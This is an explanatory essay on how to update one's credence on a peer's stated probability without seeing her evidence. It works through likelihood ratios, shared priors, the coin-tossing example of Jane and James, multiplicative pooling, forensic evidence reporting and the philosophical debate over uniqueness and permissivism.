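# Deferring to a Peer's Stated Credence Without Seeing the Evidence, and the Role of Shared Priors

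## The question and the ideas it needs

The epistemology of disagreement studies how people should adjust their opinions when they learn what others think. It is mainly a philosophers' subject, though economists and statisticians have worked on related problems. One problem in the field is how to respond to an opinion that comes without an explanation. Suppose you think there is about a 60% chance that the bakery across town opens on Mondays. You ask a friend whose judgement you trust, and she says she is 80% sure it does, but she leaves before you can ask why. How much should her estimate change yours?

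Many people would settle on 70%. Salamon and Rayhawk's essay *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* starts from the same two figures and treats averaging as the natural reflex, then gives a case in which the best answer is more extreme than either opinion. Whether 70% suits the bakery depends on facts the story leaves out: what your friend thought about the bakery before she learned anything in particular, whether she knows something you do not, and how reliable she is on this sort of question.

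### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Your friend's credence is 0.8. It is a bare credence because she gave it without her evidence or reasoning.

The prior is the credence a person holds before receiving some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence she holds after taking it into account. The posterior from one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. Your own 60% is a posterior. Suppose you began by assuming that one in three bakeries opens on Mondays, which gave you a prior of 1/3. Then you remembered a neighbour coming home with a loaf from this bakery on what you think was a Monday. Out of thirty bakeries, ten would open on Mondays and twenty would not. If you would have such a memory about six of the ten and four of the twenty,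 then ten bakeries fit what you remember, and six of those open on Mondays. Your posterior is therefore 6/10, or 60%.

Keeping only the possibilities that fit what you have learned is what the rule of conditionalization requires: your new credence should equal your old credence conditional on the thing you learned. Odds make the arithmetic shorter. They compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 1/3 becomes 1 to 2, 60% becomes 3 to 2, and 80% becomes 4 to 1. Your memory was three times as probable if the bakery opens on Mondays (six in ten) as if it does not (two in ten). That figure, 3, is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and Bayes' theorem then comes down to one multiplication:

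posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here odds of 1 to 2, multiplied by 3, give 3 to 2, which is 60% again. A ratio above 1 raises a credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

You can update on your friend's announcement in the same way. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) takes as its standard a Bayesian approach, which treats her credence of 0.8 as one more piece of evidence. Your 60% is now the prior. The new likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she is to say "80%" if the bakery opens on Mondays than if it does not. If you put that ratio at 2, your odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1, and your credence rises to 75%. But the number 80 alone does not determine the ratio. If she had assumed until recently that every shop opens every day, her 80% suggests that she has since found evidence against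 Monday opening, and her answer should lower your credence.

Easwaran and colleagues think conditionalization is correct for anyone who already has the conditional opinions it needs, but they doubt that real people often have them. They imagine you being introduced to a professor from a distant city such as Helsinki or Sydney. You might respect her view, but you are very unlikely to have worked out in advance how probable it was that she would report a given credence if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Most of the simple rules that philosophers have proposed for combining credences avoid the need for these conditional opinions.

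### Deferring, giving weight and ignoring

To defer to someone, in the sense that matters here, is to adopt her credence outright. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a weather forecaster as his example: on the supposition that her probability for rain is 60%, his own is 60% too. In symbols, you defer to an adviser about a claim H if

P(H | the adviser has credences P′) = P′(H)

where P stands for your credences and the upright bar means "on the supposition that". The equation has to hold for any set of credences you think the adviser might have. Deference is therefore a standing policy, and happening to end up at someone's number on one occasion is a different thing.

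Elga notes that a person who defers in this way relies on the adviser's information, thinking that she has everything he has and more, and on her judgement, the way she gets from information to opinion. A forecaster with excellent data no longer merits deference if she is dead drunk, because her judgement is impaired. Even a sober forecaster may lack a fact, as when Elga supposes that he has been secretly seeding the clouds and that the forecaster, who does not know this, puts rain at 5%. He should ask what her credence would be if she knew about the seeding, rather than copy her 5%. This means replacing P′(H) with P′(H | X), where X is whatever he knows and she does not.

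That correction applies to the bakery example. Even if your friend is a far better judge of opening hours than you, copying her 80% ignores the evidence of the neighbour's loaf, unless she has heard about the loaf too. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable anyway. If the forecaster had confidently predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would have concluded that she was crazy.

You can compare deferring with your other options by the likelihood ratio you assign to your friend's announcement. Ignoring her means assigning a ratio of 1, which leaves you at 60%. Deferring means assigning a ratio of 8/3, which moves you to her 80% because your odds become 3/2 × 8/3 = 4. A ratio between 1 and 8/3 moves you part of the way to 80%, and a ratio above 8/3 moves you past it.

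Philosophers more often describe this range with weights in an average. If w is the weight you put on your own opinion, your new credence is w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues use these weights to sort the positions: a steadfast person sets w close to 1, a deferential person sets it close to 0, and a conciliatory person gives others substantial weight. As a rule for revising an opinion, however, averaging requires the new credence to fall between the two starting points, which the ratio does not require.

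### Who counts as a peer

So far the friend has been someone whose judgement you trust, but the philosophical literature mostly concerns epistemic peers. The term comes from Gary Gutting, who used it in 1982 for people alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Epistemic virtues are qualities that make for good judgement, and sharing them doesn't require peers to have seen the same evidence. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, kept the virtues and added the condition that peers on a question are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments bearing on it. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe the usage that became standard, in which peers "literally share all evidence" and have equal abilities and dispositions for interpreting it.

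Someone who meets that description is a strict peer. Easwaran and colleagues use a looser notion, in which a peer is someone you take to have formed her opinion responsibly, on evidence and reasoning that probably differ from yours. This report uses "peer" on its own in a similarly loose sense, for someone you think judges the question about as well as you do, whatever evidence she may have seen. Your friend at the bus stop can be a peer about the bakery even if you have no idea whether she is a strict peer.

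The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions and bias among the factors that make a person more or less likely to be right. An advantage in one can make up for a shortfall in another, so two people can be peers, equally likely to be right, while differing on several factors. Peers can also both be poor judges, although philosophers have mostly discussed competent ones.

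Elga defines a peer differently. On his definition, someone counts a friend as his peer about a claim if he thinks that, were they to disagree about it, each would be equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. A friend with a good general record may not meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, because she knows and respects the same expert consensus. If he then learned that she denied it, he would still be more than 95% confident that the error was hers, so she is not his peer on this claim, however sensible she is in general. Two students, Janice and Danny, do meet the condition. In their past disputes over mathematics homework, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and neither was right 20% of the time. When they next get different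 answers, and neither has had more time or a clearer head, Danny has no reason to favor his own.

Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how exactly the evidence of strict peers must match. Their example is a pair of chicken-sexers, people who learn to tell male chicks from female ones by looking at many of them. According to philosophical lore, which they note is not entirely accurate, chicken-sexers apply no conscious criteria and cannot tell anyone else what to look for. Two of them examine the same chick, and one has a credence of 0.7 that it is male while the other has 0.9. They had the same sensory information, so in one way their evidence was the same. But for all they know, each was responding to a different visual cue, in which case their evidence was different. Easwaran and colleagues ask whether it even makes sense to divide such a credence into a piece of evidence and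 a response to it.

The difficulty extends beyond chicken-sexing. Oppy, in an essay also called *Disagreement*, gives two reasons why people cannot fully share their evidence by talking. They cannot put all of it into words, and they have forgotten some of it, since people properly keep a belief and discard their grounds for it. Some philosophers still keep the condition that peers have equal evidence. Palmira (2013), in *On the necessity of the evidential equality condition for epistemic peerage*, defends it as a necessary part of the definition, and Feldman and Warfield treat it as an idealization that is still useful for thinking about many real cases. Kelly compares being peers to being the same height, which also depends on how finely one measures. His comparison seems a fair reply when the evidence is a restaurant bill that both people can read, but it helps much less with the chicken-sexers,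 because nobody knows what to measure in their case.

### Evidence you have not seen and evidence you both have

The two senses of "peer" go with two questions that people often confuse. One is what to do when the other person may know something you do not. The other is what to do when you both have the same evidence and still disagree. Feldman and Warfield give an example of each. A weather forecaster finds that a competitor who is generally as good as she is has a different forecast for the weekend, and wonders whether the competitor has information she lacks. An economist expects interest rates to fall, but finds that an equally well-trained colleague with all the same information disagrees. Feldman and Warfield leave open whether the strict notion of a peer is useful for the forecaster's problem.

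When you and your friend may have different evidence, your 60% and her 80% can both be exactly right given what each of you knows. Her number then matters mainly as evidence of something you have not seen. This is common ground even for Kelly, who argues that disagreement with a strict peer gives you no good reason to change your view. He accepts that if someone has all your evidence and more, it makes sense to treat her beliefs as indicators of what the full evidence shows, since you cannot inspect it yourself.

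Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two attentive jurors who sit through the same trial and reach different views on whether the accused is guilty. Suppose the first has a credence of 0.6 in guilt and the second 0.8. Learning the second juror's credence gives the first no new evidence about the crime. At most, it gives him evidence that one of them may have misjudged the testimony. Philosophers call evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence higher-order evidence. They disagree about whether it should change the first juror's credence, and the answer depends partly on whether a given body of testimony makes only one credence rational or allows several. The debate between the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own, and steadfast views, on which you may sometimes keep yours, is mostly about cases like this one.

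Ordinary conversations mix the two situations. Friends share some of their evidence, each has some that the other lacks, and either may have reasoned badly about any of it. Unseen evidence is the better place to start, partly because someone who states only a credence has usually relied on evidence you haven't seen, and partly because this case allows a definite calculation. If you know what the other person believed beforehand, and can assume that she updated correctly on evidence separate from yours, you can use probability theory to calculate how far to move without deciding which of you reasons better. You also need that calculation before you can treat a disagreement as a sign of error, since different evidence may explain the whole gap.

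## Reading the evidence off a credence when the prior is known

Suppose your friend adds one thing before she leaves. Until last week, she says, she would have put the chance that the bakery opens on Mondays at one in three, just as you did before you remembered the neighbour's loaf. Now you know that something took her from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 4 to 1, so it multiplied her odds by 8. Bayes' theorem, run backwards, gives the likelihood ratio of her evidence:

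likelihood ratio = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

You still do not know what she found out. She may have read a notice in the shop window, or bought a roll there one Monday. You do not need to know which to update your credence that the bakery opens on Mondays, because evidence affects that credence only through its likelihood ratio, and any discovery with a ratio of 8 would have the same effect. Multiplying your own odds of 3 to 2 by 8 gives 12 to 1, or about 92%. Under conditions set out below, you would have reached the same 92% if she had told you all her evidence. For other questions, such as whether the bakery opens on Tuesdays, you would still need to know what she found out.

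The same 80% has a different meaning if she started elsewhere:

| Her prior | Likelihood ratio behind her 80% | Your 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 8 | 92% |
| 50% | 4 | 86% |
| 80% | 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 4/9 | 40% |

The 70% that many people would settle on is correct if her prior was about 72%, and not otherwise.

### Jane, James and the coin

In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start with a credence of 20% that it is biased, and both know that, if biased, it lands heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times without the other watching and updates correctly. Jane's credence rises to 65% and James's to 39%. When they meet, they have time to exchange only these two numbers.

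A head is 1.5 times as probable from the biased coin as from a fair one (0.75 against 0.5), and a tail is half as probable (0.25 against 0.5). So each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.5 and each tail halves them. From prior odds of 1 to 4, five tosses can lead to only six credences:

| Heads in five tosses | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.59 | 65% |
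| 4 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.03 | 1% |

When Jane hears "39%", she can tell that James saw four heads and a tail. She cannot tell which toss landed tails, but every order has the same likelihood ratio. She can find that ratio without the table by dividing James's odds of 39 to 61 by the prior odds of 1 to 4, which gives about 2.5. Multiplying this by the ratio for her own tosses, about 7.5, gives about 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives nearly 5 to 1, which is a credence of 83%. Anyone who had watched all ten tosses and counted nine heads would reach the same credence.

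Although James is less confident than Jane, hearing his credence should make her more confident. She should compare his 39% with the 20% he started from, not with her own 65%. His credence rose, so his tosses favoured bias. Had he said 17%, his tosses would have counted against bias, and Jane should have dropped from 65% to about 62%.

Averaging gives 52%. For Jane to fall from 65% to 52%, she would have to treat James's report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which is roughly how she ought to respond to a single tail. But he saw four heads and a tail, which should raise her credence. Different weights would not help, since no average of the two can exceed 65%. Both numbers already include the low prior. Jane reached 65% by starting at 20% and seeing five straight heads, and James reached 39% by starting at 20% and seeing his own tosses. Averaging their credences therefore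 counts the low prior twice and never combines the two sets of tosses.

Jane can update on James's announcement of 39% even if you object that it is a fact about him and not about the coin. He announces 39% if he sees four heads and a tail in any order, and the chance of that is about 40% if the coin is biased and about 16% if it is fair. Before rounding, the ratio is 2.53, the same as for the tosses themselves.

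### What has to hold

Write H for the claim, E for your evidence and F for hers, and let P stand for your credences and Q for your friend's. If you learned F directly, Bayes' theorem would multiply the odds you already have, given E, by

P(F | H and E) ÷ P(F | not-H and E)

To replace this fraction with her posterior odds divided by her prior odds, you need her evidence to be independent of yours given the claim. If the bakery does open on Mondays, your memory of the loaf must make it no more and no less likely that she would find what she found, and the same must hold if it does not open. You can then drop E from the fraction. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2010) explains why independence has to be "given the claim". Suppose two jurors each notice behaviour in the defendant that suggests guilt. What one noticed raises the probability of guilt, and so the probability that the other noticed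 something similar. Their observations are correlated, but if they are linked only through whether he is guilty, the correlation disappears once you suppose him guilty, or suppose him innocent. If Jane and James had both watched the same five tosses, the tosses would be another link, and multiplying their ratios would count them twice.

You and your friend must also agree on how probable her evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false: P(F | H) = Q(F | H), and likewise for not-H. Jane and James agree because both know that the biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. Jurors often have no such figure. One of Dietrich's jurors sees a suspicious smile on the defendant's face, which he might think twice as likely from a guilty man as from an innocent one. If you think innocent people smile like that as often as guilty people do, you will extract a ratio of 2 from his credence when your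 own ratio is 1.

Finally, the peer must have updated by conditionalization. If James were too cautious, and multiplied his odds by only the square root of the likelihood ratio from his tosses, he would announce about 28%, and Jane would end at 75% when she should be at 83%. She could catch this error, because 28% is not one of the six credences that five tosses allow. No such check would be possible if the question were about a bakery or a defendant.

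Dietrich proves a general version for groups. The correct group credences are proportional to the group's prior multiplied by each member's ratio of posterior to prior. Members can therefore report just their priors and posteriors, without describing evidence that may be too complex or too personal to put into words. The theorem assumes that the members' evidence is independent given each hypothesis, that everyone conditionalizes, and that the group accepts each member's own view of how probable his evidence was. Dietrich defends the last assumption partly on practical grounds. If one juror's evidence is a suspicious smile, the other jurors may never have thought about such smiles, and they could not judge this one without the full description that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

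### Two propositions about combining credences

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, put the point in a form that covers any number of rival hypotheses. Take a set of hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that the conditions on independence and agreement hold for each. Their Proposition 1 deals with a friend whose prior was uniform, meaning that she began with the same credence in every hypothesis. You then get the effect of learning her evidence by multiplying your credence in each hypothesis by hers and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

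P(Hᵢ | E and F) = P(Hᵢ | E) × Q(Hᵢ | F) ÷ S

where S is the sum of the products P(Hⱼ | E) × Q(Hⱼ | F) over all the hypotheses. This is multiplicative pooling, which some philosophers recommend as a general shortcut. For a yes-or-no claim, a uniform prior is 50%, and the formula amounts to multiplying your odds by hers.

Proposition 3 drops the uniform prior. If you know what your friend's prior was, and she ruled out none of the hypotheses in advance, you divide it out:

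P(Hᵢ | E and F) = [P(Hᵢ | E) × Q(Hᵢ | F) ÷ Q(Hᵢ)] ÷ S′

where S′ is the sum of the bracketed terms over all the hypotheses. In odds, for a yes-or-no claim:

your new odds = your odds × her odds ÷ her prior odds

With Jane's odds at 65 to 35, James's at 39 to 61 and prior odds of 1 to 4, the last line gives odds of about 4.75 to 1, or 83%, as before.

Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the uniform case with a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1. You and a friend both begin by treating every bias as equally likely. You toss the coin 20 times and get 5 heads, and she tosses it 20 times and gets 15. Your credences now peak at a bias of a quarter and hers at three quarters. Multiplying your credences by hers gives a single peak at one half, which is what 20 heads in 40 tosses warrant. Averaging them gives two peaks, so you expect the coin to be heavily biased one way or the other even though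 it has landed heads exactly half the time.

The propositions are safest when the hypotheses are about objective chances, as they are here. Given a particular bias, the coin's tosses are independent, and you and your friend will agree on the probability of any sequence if you both match your credence in an outcome to its known chance (David Lewis's Principal Principle). Multiplying the odds can fail for other claims, such as how the next toss will land. Suppose you each get 15 heads in 20 tosses of this coin and tell each other your credence that the next toss will land heads. Having started from 50%, you will each say 73%. Multiplying the odds gives 88%, but 30 heads in 40 tosses warrant only 74%. Independence fails because supposing that the next toss will land heads does not settle the bias, and your tosses and hers are both evidence about that bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a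 slightly adjusted average gives the right answer in this case. Alternatively, your friend could have told you her credences about the bias, and you could then have multiplied.

### When her posterior should become yours

Proposition 3 also shows when it makes sense to defer. Suppose that you share your friend's prior and have no evidence of your own. Your odds are then the same as her prior odds, and in the formula they cancel:

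your new odds = prior odds × her odds ÷ prior odds = her odds

Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool what they know and settle on a credence. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing. When the first returns with a new credence, the second should adopt it, since the first has all their shared evidence and more. Elga described deference as trust in someone's information and in her judgement. Here the second person can trust the first's information because she has the extra evidence, and her judgement because they share a prior and she updates correctly.

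Copying your friend's credence is correct if your current credence equals the one she held before her latest evidence, even if the two of you started with different priors. For example, if you are at 60% about the bakery, and she was also at 60% before she learned something that moved her to 80%, copying her 80% is correct.

If you have no evidence of your own and your prior differs from your peer's, you should not adopt her credence, but you can still use the evidence behind it. Suppose your credence is one in three and she moved from 50% to 80%. Her odds went from 1:1 to 4:1, so her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4. That takes your odds from 1:2 to 2:1, so your credence should be about 67%.

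If you defer to one person's credence, you may still need to change yours when you hear from another. A barmaid who shares Jane and James's 20% prior and has not tossed the coin should go to 65% if she hears only Jane and to 39% if she hears only James. If she hears both, she should go to 83%, a credence neither of them held. Easwaran and colleagues work through a similar case in which you start at 70% and two people who shared that prior each reach 80% from evidence they collected separately. You should then be at about 87%.

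### The break-even point

In each example so far, you compare the credence a person announces with the announcement that would have left your own credence unchanged, which Easwaran and colleagues call the break-even point. An announcement above it is evidence for the claim, and one below it is evidence against. When you know the person's prior, the break-even point is that prior, so it is 20% for James and one in three for the friend who told you her prior.

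In their example, you and two friends live in Southern California and want to know whether Saturday will be sunny for a day at the beach. All three of you know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so without a forecast each of you would have a credence of 80%. If your friends both say 80%, you have learned nothing about Saturday, even though 80% sounds like evidence of sun.

Now suppose that you have not looked into it and are still at 80%, and that each of your friends has separately found something out and says 90%. Odds of 9 to 1, divided by background odds of 4 to 1, give each friend's evidence a ratio of 2.25. Your odds become

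4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25

or a credence of about 95%. If you had used 50% as the break-even point, you would have multiplied by 9 twice and arrived at 99.7%, because you would have taken your friends' ordinary knowledge of the local climate for two fresh pieces of evidence. If instead both friends say 70%, each of them still thinks that sunshine is more likely than not, but each has found something that points to cloud. Your credence should fall to about 58%, which is below theirs as well as below yours.

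You can also use a break-even point to correct for a known bias. In another of their examples, you and another fan of the Los Angeles Clippers, a basketball team, are wondering whether the team will win tonight. If you think the other fan is an optimist who would say 60% without any evidence, you can set her break-even point at 60%, so that a report of 55% counts against a win. This gives the same result as taking her number at face value and also updating on the 40% credence of an imaginary third fan.

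### Credences that combine to something more extreme

People often find it odd that credences of 65% and 39% should combine to 83%, or that 80%, 90% and 90% should combine to 95%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, and they object to averaging because it can never produce it. With a shared prior and independent evidence, synergy occurs when both announced credences lie on the same side of the prior, and the correct combination is then more extreme than either. If they lie on opposite sides, the combination falls between them.

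So even people who agree completely may need to change their credences. Dietrich asks how confident a group should be when every member is 70% confident, and answers that it depends on their prior. He takes the example of two people who both state a credence of 75%. If they shared a prior of 50%, their combined evidence warrants 90%. If the prior was 10%, the evidence warrants nearly 99%. If the prior was 90%, each has found evidence against the claim, and their combined evidence warrants 50%.

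In that calculation, a higher prior gives a lower result, because both announcements are fixed at 75%. The higher the prior, the weaker the evidence each person needed to reach 75%. The calculation counts both people's evidence but the prior only once, so the weaker evidence lowers the result more than the higher prior raises it.

Synergy also occurs when you check someone's reasoning. Easwaran and colleagues borrow a case from David Christensen, who defends conciliatory views. A doctor calculates a drug dosage and is 97% confident in it, after allowing for her own slips in calculation. An equally qualified colleague independently reaches the same dosage and is 96% confident in it. The doctor should become more confident, whereas splitting the difference would make her less so. The colleague's credence is well above the break-even point, because someone who had not done the calculation would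 have been far less than 96% sure of that particular dosage. Her answer therefore strongly supports it. If she had glanced at the doctor's notes before calculating, her agreement would be much weaker evidence.

### Asking how far someone has moved

If someone gives you a bare credence and you can ask her only one more question, a good choice is what she thought before. People often volunteer this. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that we say things like "I used to think X, but over time I've come to think Y" when the experience behind the change is too hard to describe, hoping that the size of the shift will convey what kind of experience it was. When she doesn't mention her prior, you can sometimes infer it if her field has a standard starting assumption, or if her background is so like yours that she probably began where you did.

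The question matters most when someone is lukewarm. Salamon and Rayhawk imagine one person who thinks Jack is amazing asking another, who thinks he is only moderately amazing. The second person could hold that same opinion for different reasons. They may know Jack well and have seen his limits, in which case the first person should think less of him. Or they may have met him once and been impressed, but not by enough to overcome the fact that most people are not amazing, in which case the first person should think more of him.

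A change in credence is best measured in odds, because percentage points are misleading. A person who goes from 50% to 60% and a person who goes from 89% to 99% both move ten points, but the first multiplies her odds by 1.5 and the second by about 12.

She could also tell you the ratio itself instead of the two credences, as Salamon and Rayhawk recommend. They go a little too far when they write that sharing ratios works and sharing posteriors does not, since Jane and James managed with posteriors, each knowing the other's prior. But a listener who is given the ratio doesn't need to know the speaker's prior. Forensic science uses this idea on a large scale. Likelihood ratios come first among the types of opinion in ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the international standard for interpreting forensic findings. The expert gives the strength of the blood or handwriting evidence, and the court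 supplies its own prior. Robertson and Vignaux recommended in 1992 that an expert in a paternity case tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times".

Lund and Iyer (2022), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that under Bayes' theorem a person combines her own prior with her own likelihood ratio, not with somebody else's. On their view, a juror who hears an expert report a ratio of 1,000 should treat the report as a piece of evidence and work out her own ratio for it. If she has no idea how such experts perform, even a very large reported ratio may be weak evidence for her. Lund and Iyer would therefore like experts to concentrate on data about how often their methods give the right answer.

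Lund and Iyer had made the same case in 2017, and a group of forensic scientists answered it in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*. The scientists argue that everyone agrees a court should not accept an expert's ratio without examining it, and that nobody advocates the practice Lund and Iyer attack. They also maintain that the ratio is still the most informative summary an expert can give. The 1992 wording suggests that the practice did have advocates, though it is a recommendation about how to testify and does not forbid cross-examination.

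Lund and Iyer are right about the principle, and Jane followed their procedure when she asked how probable it was that James would announce 39%. She got his ratio back because she knew his prior, knew how he would update and agreed with him about the coin. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that anyone who knows these things will reach the same credence whether she updates on the announcement or divides out the prior. A juror listening to a handwriting expert usually knows none of them, and the number she works out may be far from his.

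## When the other person's prior is unknown or different

Jane could work out what James had seen because she knew he began with a credence of 20% that the coin was biased. Suppose instead that she knows only his final credence of 39%, and not where he began or how many times he tossed the coin. He may have begun at 20% and seen four heads and a tail, as before. But he would also have ended at 39% if he had begun at 50% and seen four heads and three tails, or begun at 80% and seen four heads and five tails.

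| James's prior | His tosses | Likelihood ratio | Jane's 65% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 heads, 1 tail | 2.53 | 83% |
| 50% | 4 heads, 3 tails | 0.63 | 55% |
| 80% | 4 heads, 5 tails | 0.16 | 23% |

Jane keeps her own 20% prior in every row and uses James's prior only to help infer his tosses. If he began at 80%, he must have seen strong evidence against bias, because a biased coin should land heads about seven times in nine.

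If she has a credence for each of James's three possible priors, she can average the three results with those credences as weights. If, after hearing James, she thinks the three priors equally likely, the average (taken before rounding) is about 53%. This is close to the 52% she would get by averaging her credence with his, but the match is a coincidence of the weights. If she were more than about 61% confident that James began at 20%, as she did, and divided the rest equally between 50% and 80%, she should end up above 65%.

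She has to use the weights she holds after hearing James, because his number is also evidence about his prior. Suppose that before he spoke, she thought the three priors were equally likely, and that he was equally likely to have tossed the coin five, seven or nine times. Since she is already fairly confident that the coin is biased, she should think four heads in five tosses a much more likely result than four in nine. After hearing "39%", she should be about 50% confident that his prior was 20%, about 33% that it was 50%, and about 17% that it was 80%. That leaves her at 63%, close to where she started. If she had known that he made exactly five tosses, she could have deduced that his prior was 20%, because nobody who starts at 50% or 80% can reach 39% in five tosses.

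A rough idea of the prior is often good enough. If Jane knows only that James's prior was between 15% and 25%, her final credence should be between 78% and 87%. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that outside formal settings we seldom know another person's current credence exactly either, so the precise rules are approximations anyway.

### Knowing more and judging better

So far Jane has wanted to remove the influence of James's prior to learn about his tosses. But she might think his prior is worth taking into account. Pettigrew and Weisberg use the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between database experts, who have evidence you lack, and analyst experts, who are better than you at telling what the evidence supports. You could learn from an analyst expert's opinion even if she had only your evidence. Elga's forecaster was both kinds of expert, since he trusted her information and her judgement.

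If you regard someone purely as a database expert, you should divide out her prior as before, even if you think it was silly. If you also regard her as something of an analyst, dividing out her prior discards part of what she has to offer, since a prior can reflect insight as well as prejudice.

A simple way to keep some of her prior is to multiply your odds by hers and stop there. This is multiplicative pooling without the correction, and it is also what people are left with when they don't know the other person's prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg's Proposition 4 identifies what the result amounts to. For a yes-or-no claim, with independent evidence and agreed likelihoods, it takes one line of algebra:

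your odds × her odds = (your prior odds × her prior odds) × (your likelihood ratio × her likelihood ratio)

The first bracket is a prior that neither of you held, and the second is the combined evidence. By multiplying, you adopt this compromise prior and then conditionalize it on everything the two of you have learned.

In Jane's case, the multiplication gives 55% whatever James's prior was, but the prior behind that 55% depends on where he began. If James began at 50%, his even odds leave hers unchanged, and 55% is exactly what she should believe on her own prior. If he began at 80%, his odds of 4 to 1 cancel her 1 to 4, so the compromise prior is 50%. If he began at 20%, the compromise prior is odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%, far below the probability of bias that either of them started with.

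Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a case where the compromise makes sense. Two people are thinking about the chance of a novel kind of event, and neither has any data. One has thought of a reason why the chance should be high, and the other has thought of a reason why it should be low. The first person's prior is the one you would hold if you had started by treating every chance as equally likely and had then seen the event occur once. The second person's is the one you would hold if you had instead seen it fail to occur once. If each gives the other's reason as much weight as a single observation, they should both believe what someone would believe after seeing one occurrence and one failure. Multiplying their priors gives that answer. Averaging them gives a flat prior, as though neither had thought of anything. If the event then happens once, the pair who multiplied should put the probability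 of a second occurrence at 60%, and the pair who averaged at 67%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend the compromise only where a person's reasons behave like data in this way. You may instead dismiss her prior, or trust it enough to replace your own with it. Even if you would give weight to both priors, multiplication may not combine them correctly. For example, if Jane and James both took their 20% from the same fact about how common biased coins are, James's prior contains no insight that Jane lacks, and the 6% comes from counting that fact twice.

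### Whether one body of evidence allows two credences

Jane could avoid most of this trouble if she were entitled to assume that any sensible person would have started with the same prior. Whether she is depends on the dispute over uniqueness, which Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) define in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* as the view that two people with the same total evidence cannot rationally hold different outright beliefs or credences. If uniqueness is true, and James was rational and knew exactly what Jane knew about the coin beforehand, he started at 20%. Permissivists deny uniqueness, so they can allow that he may have started elsewhere without making a mistake.

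Richard Feldman supported uniqueness with cases where it seems intuitively right, and Roger White argued that permissivism has absurd consequences. If your evidence allows you either of two opinions, nothing seems wrong with switching back and forth between them without learning anything new. You would also have to regard the opinion you don't hold as just as fit to act on as the one you do. Thomas Kelly replied that these arguments count only against one person having two options. They leave open that you and your friend each have exactly one rational response to the evidence, and that yours differs from hers.

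Kelly also suggested how this might come about. William James wrote of two competing aims in forming opinions, believing what is true and avoiding error. A bold person accepts more risk of error than a cautious person for the chance of being right. If both attitudes are reasonable, the two people might reasonably respond differently to the same evidence. Miriam Schoenfield, another permissivist, describes people as having different standards for weighing evidence. She holds that you can coherently think your own standards are more accurate and still regard someone else's as rational.

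### The argument from relying on each other

Dogramaci and Horowitz reply to the permissivists with an argument about what we use the word "rational" for. It has five steps:

1. People praise and criticise each other's beliefs as reasonable or irrational all the time, and this practice serves some goal they have.
2. The goal isn't consistency. People criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are consistent down to the last detail, and nobody gains much from making a conspiracy theorist consistent.
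3. The goal isn't simply to make each other's beliefs reliable. A well-known example in epistemology is a clairvoyant whose hunches are accurate but who has no reason to trust them. People call his beliefs irrational all the same.
4. The practice would make sense if it led people to use the same reliable rules for forming opinions. Another person's conclusion would then be the one you would have reached with her evidence.
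5. Praising rationality leads people to the same rules only if there is one set of rational rules, as uniqueness implies.

Dogramaci and Horowitz conclude that uniqueness is part of the best explanation of a practice we already have, which is a reason to accept it. They call someone who meets the description in the fourth step an epistemic surrogate. If a colleague looks into Bob's office and reports that he is there, you can believe it as if you had looked yourself. Surrogates can also divide up the work of reasoning. Most people who accept Fermat's Last Theorem haven't gone through Andrew Wiles's proof but trust that he used only steps they would accept. A surrogate can forget her evidence as long as she remembers what she concluded from it. There are exceptions to trusting a surrogate, such as when you have just seen that Bob's office is empty and your colleague says he is in.

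The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a permissivist can resist it by offering a rival explanation. Dogramaci and Horowitz consider a permissivist who relies only on people who share her rules, while granting that some people who don't share them are also rational. They reply that we tend to call people irrational when we distrust their judgment. For example, someone who distrusts his sister's political opinions says that she has been brainwashed, and she calls him paranoid when she ignores his advice about driving in bad weather. The permissivist would also have to track rationality and trustworthiness separately, and it is hard to see why she would bother tracking rationality.

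Another objection is that permitting only one credence is too strict, since it would be useful enough for people to have similar credences. Dogramaci and Horowitz compare this with a company dress code. A rule requiring one particular model of khakis is harder to follow than a rule requiring any khakis, because that model may be hard to find. They argue that credences are different, since a credence of 0.6 is no harder to obtain than one of 0.5. They add that a standard can be worth having even if almost nobody meets it, as when a teacher gets better essays by rarely giving an A+.

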